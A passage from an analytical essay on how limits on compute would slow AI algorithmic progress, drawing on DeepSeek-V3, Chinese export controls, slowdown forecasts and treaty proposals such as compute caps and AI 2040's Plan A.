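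By these figures, making up for a fivefold cut in compute would take roughly 15 to 70 times as many researchers. No laboratory could recruit that many qualified people. Better researchers might help far more, since the sixfold gain in the survey of eight would more than make up for the cut. But few companies can replace their whole staff with people as good as their best employee, and the gain was estimated with today's compute, so it might be smaller with less.

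All these powers describe fairly small changes from today's position, so they give little information about the elasticity. Suppose compute has a weight of 0.4 in the CES formula and labour 0.6. A fivefold cut in compute then slows research by a factor of 2.6 if the elasticity is 0.5, 1.9 if it is 1, and 1.6 if it is 2. A hundredfold cut slows it by factors of 41, 6.3 and 2.4 at the same elasticities. "About half as fast" is therefore a reasonable estimate for moderate limits whichever side is right about the elasticity, but the estimate for severe limits depends heavily on it.

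### When the researchers run on chips

So far, a cut in compute has left the number of researchers unchanged. That stops being true when AI does the research, because every AI researcher needs chips to run on. Whitfill and Wu write total labour as

L = H + A × K_inf / c

where H is human labour, K_inf is the compute available for running AI models, and c is the compute that one AI researcher takes before any gains in efficiency.

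If AI does all the research, a fivefold cut in all compute reduces both experiments and labour fivefold. The CES formula then gives a fivefold fall in research effort at every elasticity, because labour can't make up for the lost compute when it runs on compute too. Only the duplication exponent λ reduces the slowdown. If λ is 0.7, progress slows by a factor of about 3.

Greenblatt used the same logic to estimate that, with fully automated research, five times less compute would make progress 3.5 times slower. A cut would reduce the number of AI researchers but not their speed or ability, and losing parallel workers does less harm than slowing each one down. The survey figures he used give a power of 0.43 for experiments and 0.32 for the number of AI researchers, which together imply that progress would be 3.3 times slower. He rounded this up because experiments may matter more once labour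 is abundant, and because less compute might also make the AI researchers slower.

Research at the leading companies is now between these two cases. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how large the share has become. As the share grows, the effect of a compute limit should move from Greenblatt's first figure towards his second.

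Better algorithms can partly offset a cut in compute by reducing the compute needed to run each AI researcher. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a baseline in which efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a laboratory whose compute was cut fivefold would regain its original AI workforce in about 21 months. This assumes that efficiency would improve just as fast with a fifth of the compute, which is disputed.

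Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do. AI progress lets AI take over more tasks and do more work per chip on the tasks it already does. Neither is enough alone, because taking over more tasks spreads a fixed stock of chips more thinly, and the tasks left to humans limit how much extra work per chip can raise output. With the paper's elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, automating half of them can raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited chips.

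Chips set a second limit, since total output can't exceed the combined supply of human and AI labour. If a company's chips can do ten times as much work as its human staff, output can be at most 11 times what the humans produce alone. Cutting compute to a fifth lowers that maximum to three times.

For progress to accelerate with no additional chips or people, each doubling of cumulative research has to more than double both the efficiency of AI labour and the output that the remaining human tasks would allow if chips were unlimited. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling raises efficiency 2.1-fold, which is barely enough, and raises that output about 11-fold. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with uncertain inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the disputed rate of efficiency progress alone.

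The model leaves out experiment compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes experiments and holds their compute constant while AI labour grows with better software. Its results therefore depend on the same unknown elasticity.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, without choosing an elasticity. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so to sustain the same progress without more chips or people, a 7-point gain would have to triple research effort, which is about 15 per cent more effort per point.

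The recent figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If AI tools made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that range, as its staff reported in a survey, productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

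This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues used the 2024 language-model study's estimate of a threefold improvement each year. With Anson Ho's later estimate of tenfold, and all else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point, which is below the 9 per cent. If the higher rate is right, research might accelerate even under a limit that held compute constant, at least until experiments became the bottleneck.

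Even unlimited research labour can't replace the compute that a large training run needs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. If A and T are both 1, doubling the quality of the algorithms changes nothing, while doubling both makes capability four times as great. Real improvements are less extreme, since the Transformer also helped in small models, but extra researchers can't make up for the part of a gain that appears only at larger scale.

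## What have AI developers with little compute achieved?

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a real test of how a compute limit affects progress. Since 2022, they have restricted which chips capable developers in China can buy, while American companies have kept buying the best ones. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. That seems short for companies with perhaps a tenth of the compute, but the implications for a limit on all developers depend on how the Chinese companies kept up.

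### What Chinese developers could buy

The controls have changed often and never cut off the supply completely. When the US restricted Nvidia's most powerful chips in 2022, Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips than the H100. The US restricted the H800 too in October 2023, and Nvidia developed a weaker chip, the H20. From April 2025 the H20 also needed a licence, and RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result. The US cleared the H20 again a few months later.

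In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is much more capable than the H20. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, each chip had to pass tests in the US, and the US charged a 25 per cent tariff.

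Beijing then became an obstacle too. By May 2026 the US had approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but they held off after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. China wants its companies to buy domestic chips and reportedly worries that the H200s contain hidden vulnerabilities. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending in October, but Financial Express also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

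On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it no longer ships these chips to China, but did not explain why. The US government never approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. Earlier US guidance treated renting out computing power as a service outside the export rules, which left the legal status of this route unsettled, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule that took effect in November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s.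 At the speed DeepSeek achieved in 2024, that many chips could repeat the final training run of its V3 model in about five months.

Chinese chips are improving, but Epoch AI describes their software as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". It expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them, and to accept higher costs on Chinese ones when they can't.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

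DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the best-documented case of a strong model from a developer under these controls. Its final training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from earlier that year, took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, as Josephson points out. DeepSeek-V3 used about an eleventh of the chip time and did better on most standard tests.

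Most of the saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, so this tenfold difference in arithmetic accounts for nearly all of the elevenfold difference in chip time. The tenfold figure doesn't isolate the benefit of the design, but it is in line with the gain of more than sevenfold in Ant Group's controlled comparison.

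DeepSeek used low-precision arithmetic to reduce the compute needed for training. Developers usually store the numbers inside a model in 16 bits during training, but DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in 8. Using 8 bits halves the memory needed for the parameters and could in theory double the speed, but it also causes larger rounding errors. DeepSeek's engineers gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that one very large value would reduce the accuracy of only its own group, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. They also found that the H800 rounds running totals too coarsely, with errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test, so they regularly moved partial sums to a more precise part of the chip.

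Much of this benefit does not show up in the elevenfold comparison. By the figures above, each H800 did about as much useful arithmetic per hour as each of Meta's H100s, despite its slower connections. Low precision and careful scheduling of the traffic between chips probably helped make up for those connections.

Latent attention mostly saves memory after training, when people use the model. As a model writes, it stores numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. DeepSeek trained V3 to compress these numbers. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 7 gigabytes instead of 52. This lets a company serve more users, or generate more text for reinforcement learning, on the same chips, but it explains little of V3's short training time.

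### What the $5.6 million leaves out

V3's final training cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, but many people took it as the cost of building a leading model.

One of the excluded experiments took a good deal of compute, even though it tested a technique for saving compute. Before using 8-bit training in V3, DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. Based on DeepSeek's figures for operations per token, the larger trial took about 4 per cent as much compute as V3's final run, and the 16-bit run needed for comparison took about as much again.

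The total also leaves out the cost of training other models that DeepSeek used to develop V3. DeepSeek had already tested latent attention and its version of mixture of experts in DeepSeek-V2, a model with 236 billion parameters. It also used one of its R1 reasoning models to improve V3's reasoning.

If final runs made up the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the $5.6 million would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million, excluding salaries. The $5.6 million is also based on the price of renting chips. Buying 2,048 chips at an illustrative price of $30,000 each would cost about $61 million, before the building, network and power.

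The comparison with Llama still holds, because Meta's 30.84 million hours also cover only the final training. But comparing the cost of one DeepSeek run with an American company's whole budget is a mistake.

### The gap in 2026

Chinese developers have since trained larger models, but their training runs remain small by American standards. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the models' scores on its Capabilities Index.

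| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
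| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai (Zhipu) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | no estimate | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | no estimate | 158.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | no score |

Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's performance less than six months later with roughly a tenth of the compute. It scored about the same as Grok 4 with less than an eightieth of the compute, though Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

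All of these models except Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test favours open models, because one counts as level with the leading model if it wins in as few as 5 per cent of resampled comparisons. If the open model's central score has to be higher than the leading model's, the average lag is six months.

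The real gap may be even longer than six months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. One informal comparison suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. American companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so the estimate doesn't include those models.

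Tests of cyber skills give similar or slightly longer lags. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro match closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. The tests and models differ, so it is hard to tell whether the gap is closing.

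The newest Chinese models seem more useful than their predecessors. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that American companies earn money from, and that DeepSeek's R1 could not. Kimi K3 came out a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and appeared to match the leading American models on headline benchmarks. But scaling01 argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that those results don't settle whether Chinese models have caught up.

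Chinese developers describe compute as a constraint. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek write that the cost of huge clusters is a serious barrier for smaller teams. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

### Does scarcity make researchers more efficient?

Some people take DeepSeek's success as evidence that a shortage of chips pushes researchers to find better algorithms. If they are right, limits on compute would be partly self-defeating, since developers everywhere could use the methods that restricted teams publish. It would also support Barnett's view that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

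Having little compute could plausibly help a developer improve its algorithms. A company with small training runs loses less when an unusual design fails and may have more need to save compute, whereas a company with large runs may prefer methods it already trusts. Epoch AI cites latent attention and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, as examples of DeepSeek's good judgement.

DeepSeek designed V3 to suit the chips it had. Data moves about three times as fast between chips in the same machine as between machines, so DeepSeek had the model send each token to at most four machines. Even with this limit, training would have spent about as long on communication as on calculation, so DeepSeek wrote software that did both at once and avoided most of the delay.

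But these techniques mainly make up for slow connections, and the H800 was not short of arithmetic speed. They also seem to have recovered only part of what better hardware would provide. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the connections between machines limit V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user, even in ideal conditions. With the faster connections in one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, which Chinese companies can't legally buy, the limit would be about 1,200, though the researchers stress that nobody has tested this figure.

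Researchers elsewhere had already developed mixture of experts, 8-bit training and multi-token prediction. DeepSeek improved these methods and made them work together in a very large model. Companies with plenty of compute made many of the largest discoveries, and they can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

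Better evidence comes from comparing two models in the table that took almost the same compute to train. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other, but Qwen3 scored 5 points higher. If tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, this gap corresponds to roughly a twofold advantage in efficiency. However, the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, and Alibaba may have tuned its model more closely to the benchmarks. OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to put its best methods into a model it gave away.

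The record therefore shows that scarcity affects which problems researchers work on. It is much weaker evidence that scarcity increases their overall progress, because nobody knows what the same people would have found with more chips. Josephson argues that the controls slow the discovery of large improvements, since the innovations that helped V3 most work best at scale. But DeepSeek developed and used such methods under the controls, so V3 shows at most that stricter limits might have prevented that.

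### Copying and distillation

A short lag could also mean that followers benefit from what richer laboratories have discovered. Followers know which ideas work, can hire people who worked on them, and can train on the output of stronger models. This would help them catch up without making them better at finding new ideas.

Reasoning models are the clearest example. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. DeepSeek had to work out much of the method itself, but committing chips to the approach was much less risky because OpenAI had already shown that it worked.

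Distillation can save more compute, though probably not enough to explain a tenfold gap by itself. DeepSeek used R1's output to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8 for R1. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9, so a small model can learn only part of what a much larger one can do. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, and by much more for narrow skills such as mathematics.

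Distilling a model doesn't take an enormous amount of text. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on output from its Claude models, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected as many as 100 billion tokens. Neither Anthropic's accusation nor Epoch AI's estimate establishes how much any of the companies gained.

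A rough calculation suggests that copying and distillation could account for most of the gap in compute. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which came out nearly six months later with a slightly lower score. If algorithms and data improve tenfold a year, six months of ordinary progress would account for a factor of three. That leaves a factor of almost four, which is within the range Epoch AI suggests for distillation. Unusually efficient research might also explain some of that remainder, but it isn't needed. The calculation depends on a speculative estimate of GPT-5's compute and an uncertain rate of progress.

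Followers can't rely on copying alone, however. MiniMax and Z.ai spend most of their research compute on experiments, and a distilled model usually needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings. Richer companies also copy from poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish their methods, as DeepSeek does. A published method that halves the compute everyone needs makes the whole field more efficient but leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

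Under a worldwide compute limit, methods such as latent attention would still save compute, but developers would have no laboratory with more compute to test compute-intensive ideas first, and no models from such a laboratory to distil. The speed at which Chinese companies catch up today is therefore a poor guide to how fast anyone would advance under such a limit.

### Why the controls are an imperfect experiment

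Chinese companies' lag behind American ones doesn't measure the effect of the restriction alone, because the two groups can learn from each other. American companies' models and published research help Chinese companies, so the lag shows how well Chinese companies do when they can learn from unrestricted competitors. American companies may also have progressed faster because of DeepSeek's published methods, so their record doesn't show what would have happened without controls.

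A steady lag could mean that the controls made little difference, or that they stopped Chinese companies from overtaking American ones. Epoch AI suspects that neither the gap in compute nor the gap in capability has changed much, which would fit the view that compute largely determines who leads. It has little confidence in this suspicion because good figures for total compute are scarce.

The controls also explain only part of the difference in compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and the two smaller companies might have spent far less than Anthropic even with unrestricted access to chips. The Chinese government has blocked some of the chips that the US government approved for export. Some Chinese developers have also used smuggled chips or rented capacity abroad, so legal sales don't show how much compute they had.

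Finally, even a restricted company can have a lot of compute. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had about 400 times the capacity allowed by the hardware cap that Barnett considers, which is 5,000 trillion FLOP/s. They let DeepSeek run large trials and train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Neither would be practical with the five H100s that such a cap allows.

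## Which limits on compute would slow progress, and by how much?

Chinese companies can learn from rivals that have far more chips, but no company could do this under a limit that applied to everyone. How much such a limit would slow algorithmic progress depends on what it restricts.

### What each kind of limit restricts

A cap on single training runs mainly limits realisation, because developers can't build the larger models in which scale-dependent improvements help most. It still allows many smaller experiments. By the rough calculation above, the compute OpenAI used for research in 2024, excluding final training runs, was enough for a thousand runs of 10^24 FLOP.

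A cap on hardware or on total operations also restricts discovery, because experiments and final runs compete for the same capacity. Sixteen H100s at 25 per cent of peak speed do about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Their owner could use the year for one run of that size, or for twelve trials of 10^22 FLOP with no capacity left for a final run.

Slower growth in the supply of compute gradually affects both discovery and realisation. Companies can still do everything they did before, but each year the size of their largest possible training run and the number of experiments they can do fall further below what faster growth would have allowed.

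### From slower compute to slower algorithms

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the effect of slower growth. They use the research equation from the section on researchers, but treat experiment compute E as the only input:

Ȧ = θ × A^(1−b) × E^λ

A is again the quality of algorithms. The exponent b, which is 1 − φ in the earlier notation, is positive, and a larger b means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

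Ȧ/A = θ × E^λ / A^b

This rate is steady only if E^λ and A^b grow equally fast. E^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of E, and A^b at b times the growth rate of A, so in the long run

growth of A = (λ/b) × growth of E

If algorithms improve faster than this, A^b outgrows E^λ and progress slows until the two grow at the same rate again. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment takes months at compute's current growth rate.

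Halving the exponential growth rate of experiment compute therefore halves the exponential growth rate of algorithms in the long run. Halving such a rate turns fourfold growth a year into twofold.

If compute stops growing, algorithms keep improving for a while because researchers still have their existing chips, but progress slows. Suppose algorithms had been improving threefold a year and b is 1. Their growth rate halves within 11 months, and after five years they are 6.5 times better, instead of the 243 times better they would have been at the earlier rate. If b is 0.5, they are 14 times better after five years.

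A one-off cut in compute causes a lasting but fixed delay. If a laboratory loses four-fifths of its experiment compute and then expands it at the old rate, algorithmic progress slows at first but returns to its previous pace. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/b at OpenAI, which would make the delay about 17 months if algorithms improve threefold a year.

### How long are the delays?

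The forecast concerns the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of software task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon rises as a power of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If experiments and training each keep a constant share of research compute, the time horizon then grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of research compute.

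The power law relating training compute to time horizon was tested on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share a training recipe but differ in size. On logarithmic axes, lines with a common slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within each combination of family and test, or 95 per cent after a correction for models whose size and amount of training text were out of balance. At this slope, ten times more training compute lengthens the time horizon about 2.8-fold. However, two families are limited evidence, and the curve may flatten at its upper end.

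The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under this forecast, AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. It will complete them 80 per cent of the time seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If returns to compute diminish, the delays are longer. For completing week-long tasks half the time, the delay grows from two years to seven.

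The delays are more useful than the dates, which depend on the seven-month doubling time continuing.

### Is compute the only research input?

The proportionality comes from the model's assumptions. Compute and time horizons both grew exponentially, but so did staff and spending, and smooth trends can't show whether compute, staff or spending caused the progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that treating compute as the only research input is open to dispute.

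In an appendix they add human labour, using a Cobb–Douglas formula with weights of 0.67 for labour and 0.33 for compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small partly because much of the slowdown comes from training compute, which lengthens time horizons directly.

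The effect on algorithms alone is smaller. If growth in research compute slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, the same figures imply that algorithmic progress would slow from 2.1-fold to 1.7-fold a year, a fall of about 30 per cent in its exponential growth rate. Even with no growth in compute, algorithms would keep improving 1.35-fold a year as long as staff kept growing at the same rate.

The company budgets discussed earlier suggest the reverse of these weights, with compute mattering about twice as much as labour. Swapping the weights raises the slowdown in algorithms from 30 to 43 per cent. The slowdown would be the full 50 per cent if hiring slowed along with compute, which is plausible because the same investors pay for both.

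Suppose AI does all the research, and better algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers. With compute frozen, progress still decays if the labour weight times λ/b is below 1. The appendix's figures give a product of 0.64. Progress would instead accelerate if λ/b were above about 1.5, and an estimate from one company can't rule that out.

The model also assumes that an algorithmic improvement is equally valuable at every scale. If many improvements are worth more in larger runs, slower growth in training compute would reduce measured progress more than the model predicts.

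### Slower growth without a law

Compute growth may slow even if no government limits it. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that companies will have to wait longer and longer for each increase in compute. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but to get many more it needs new buildings, power plants and eventually chip factories.

| What the company needs | Compute investment | Estimated wait |
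|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The wait matters because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They would rather fund a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. If OpenAI's compute stock kept growing 2.2-fold a year in value, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer waits, Epoch AI expects it to reach that value around 2035.

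That delay implies that value grows about 1.5-fold a year. If computing performance per dollar keeps improving 1.3-fold a year, as in Barnett's figures, growth in operations per second falls from 2.9-fold to 2-fold a year. The exponential growth rate is then about a third lower, so in the simple slowdown model algorithmic progress would also slow by a third.

A limit on compute might reduce experiments before it slows the growth of the largest models. Epoch AI expected that companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. If those chips came from research, discovery would slow.

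The slowdown hadn't affected OpenAI's spending by 2026, when its compute budget was about three times that of 2025, but its longer-term plans imply slower growth. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* reports that the company's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, about threefold a year. Reaching 30 gigawatts by 2030 would require capacity to grow only about 1.7-fold a year, although newer chips should do more work per watt.

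Companies can also shorten the wait by building data centres faster. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while one to two years is typical. Epoch AI doubts that such efforts can prevent a slowdown but thinks the slowdown could be smaller than its best guess.

### How fast does a fixed cap erode?

A fixed cap on training runs becomes less strict every year as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at all intellectual tasks. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took four to five times that much compute.

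If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of three each year, then after five years a training run at the cap can reach performance that would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. If the compute needed halves only every 13 months, the figure is about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The table adds other rates from earlier sections.

| Assumed rate of progress | Yearly improvement | What a run of 10^24 FLOP matches after five years |
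|---|---|---|
| Model recipes alone, small 2026 experiment | 1.24-fold | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Recipes and public datasets, same experiment | 1.57-fold | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Halving every 13 months | 1.9-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The 2024 language-model estimate, rounded | 3-fold | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 10^29 FLOP |

If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, a developer working at the cap could, after about four years, match what GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP would achieve with the algorithms available at the start. It would take six and a half years if efficiency doubled every 13 months, and less than two if it improved tenfold a year.

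None of these rates was measured at 10^24 FLOP with compute held constant. The 13-month rate assumes 10^18 FLOP and comes almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer, which developers have already made. Future progress under the cap would have to come from new methods and data, so it could be much slower than in the past unless researchers find another improvement as large as the Transformer.

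### Two proposals

Scher and colleagues expect a compute cap alone to fail, so their proposed treaty also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence. They expect this first because algorithmic efficiency steadily triples each year. Second, progress sometimes jumps. The Transformer cut the compute needed by 7.2-fold, according to the 2024 estimate they cite, which equals about two years of ordinary progress. Third, a completely different way of building AI might need far less compute.

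Under the treaty, led by the United States and China, developers would need approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At 25 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a month, but would need eight years for 10^24. Algorithms would have to become eight times more efficient for such a cluster to match the original cap of 10^24 FLOP within a year. That would take about two years if efficiency triples every year, and just over three if it doubles every 13 months.

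Inspectors would also interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers, and check that approved runs use only known methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments don't yet have the political will for the treaty.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) instead recommends letting compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought reports that the plan's largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035.

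The plan depends on knowing where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to monitored data centres. There, both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same pace. The remaining 1.5 per cent could support a secret project, but by the scenario's calculations, it would take such a project more than a decade to develop AI that could rapidly improve itself.

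*Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a follow-up from the project, explains why the plan slows algorithmic progress but lets compute grow. A secret project can use any published or leaked algorithm, but it can't copy other developers' chips. Better algorithms would therefore help a secret project directly, while more compute in monitored data centres wouldn't.

The plan also builds up a large stock of compute that becomes dangerous if the agreement fails. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes runaway self-improvement about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2040, self-improvement would be about 600 times faster than at the start, and a year's progress might take a day. One reader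 replies that some research steps take time however many chips are available, so this estimate is probably too high.

Davidson leans towards halting hardware growth first and letting software improve slowly, though he is unsure which approach is better overall. The AI Futures Project concedes that a version of its plan based on limiting compute would be easier to enforce. But Davidson thinks large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller models with more advanced algorithms. He suggests favouring scale-dependent algorithms, which are of little use to anyone with few chips, to keep new software from helping secret projects.

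### Does scale-dependence favour a cap?

Forethought argues that scale-dependence strengthens the case for a hard cap on training runs. If much of the threefold yearly improvement came from old methods becoming more valuable in larger runs, that part would stop under the cap. The cap would then stay effective for longer than the threefold rate implies, and governments would have less reason to restrict research.

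Forethought thinks the same evidence makes AI 2040's plan harder to carry out, for two reasons. First, good ideas become easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold at today's scale, so somebody would probably find it. Second, larger runs may allow new kinds of improvement that nobody could have detected before.

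Methods that regulators had already identified and banned would also become more tempting. The advantage of a banned method with an exponent one-fifth larger would grow tenfold as compute increased a millionfold, from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP, as in the first section's example.

Forethought acknowledges that the best evidence concerns training loss and doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and that the 13-month rate would differ at another level of compute. It adds that past algorithms may be a poor guide to future ones, since progress at a level of compute nobody has reached could be slower or faster.

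The argument is also weaker for a high cap. If Gundlach and colleagues' formula holds far beyond the range of their data, the Transformer is about 1,200 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^24 FLOP. A cap at that level would therefore allow most of the benefit of a similar discovery. A lower cap would hold back more of these gains, but it would also forbid many more existing uses of AI.

### What could still erode a cap

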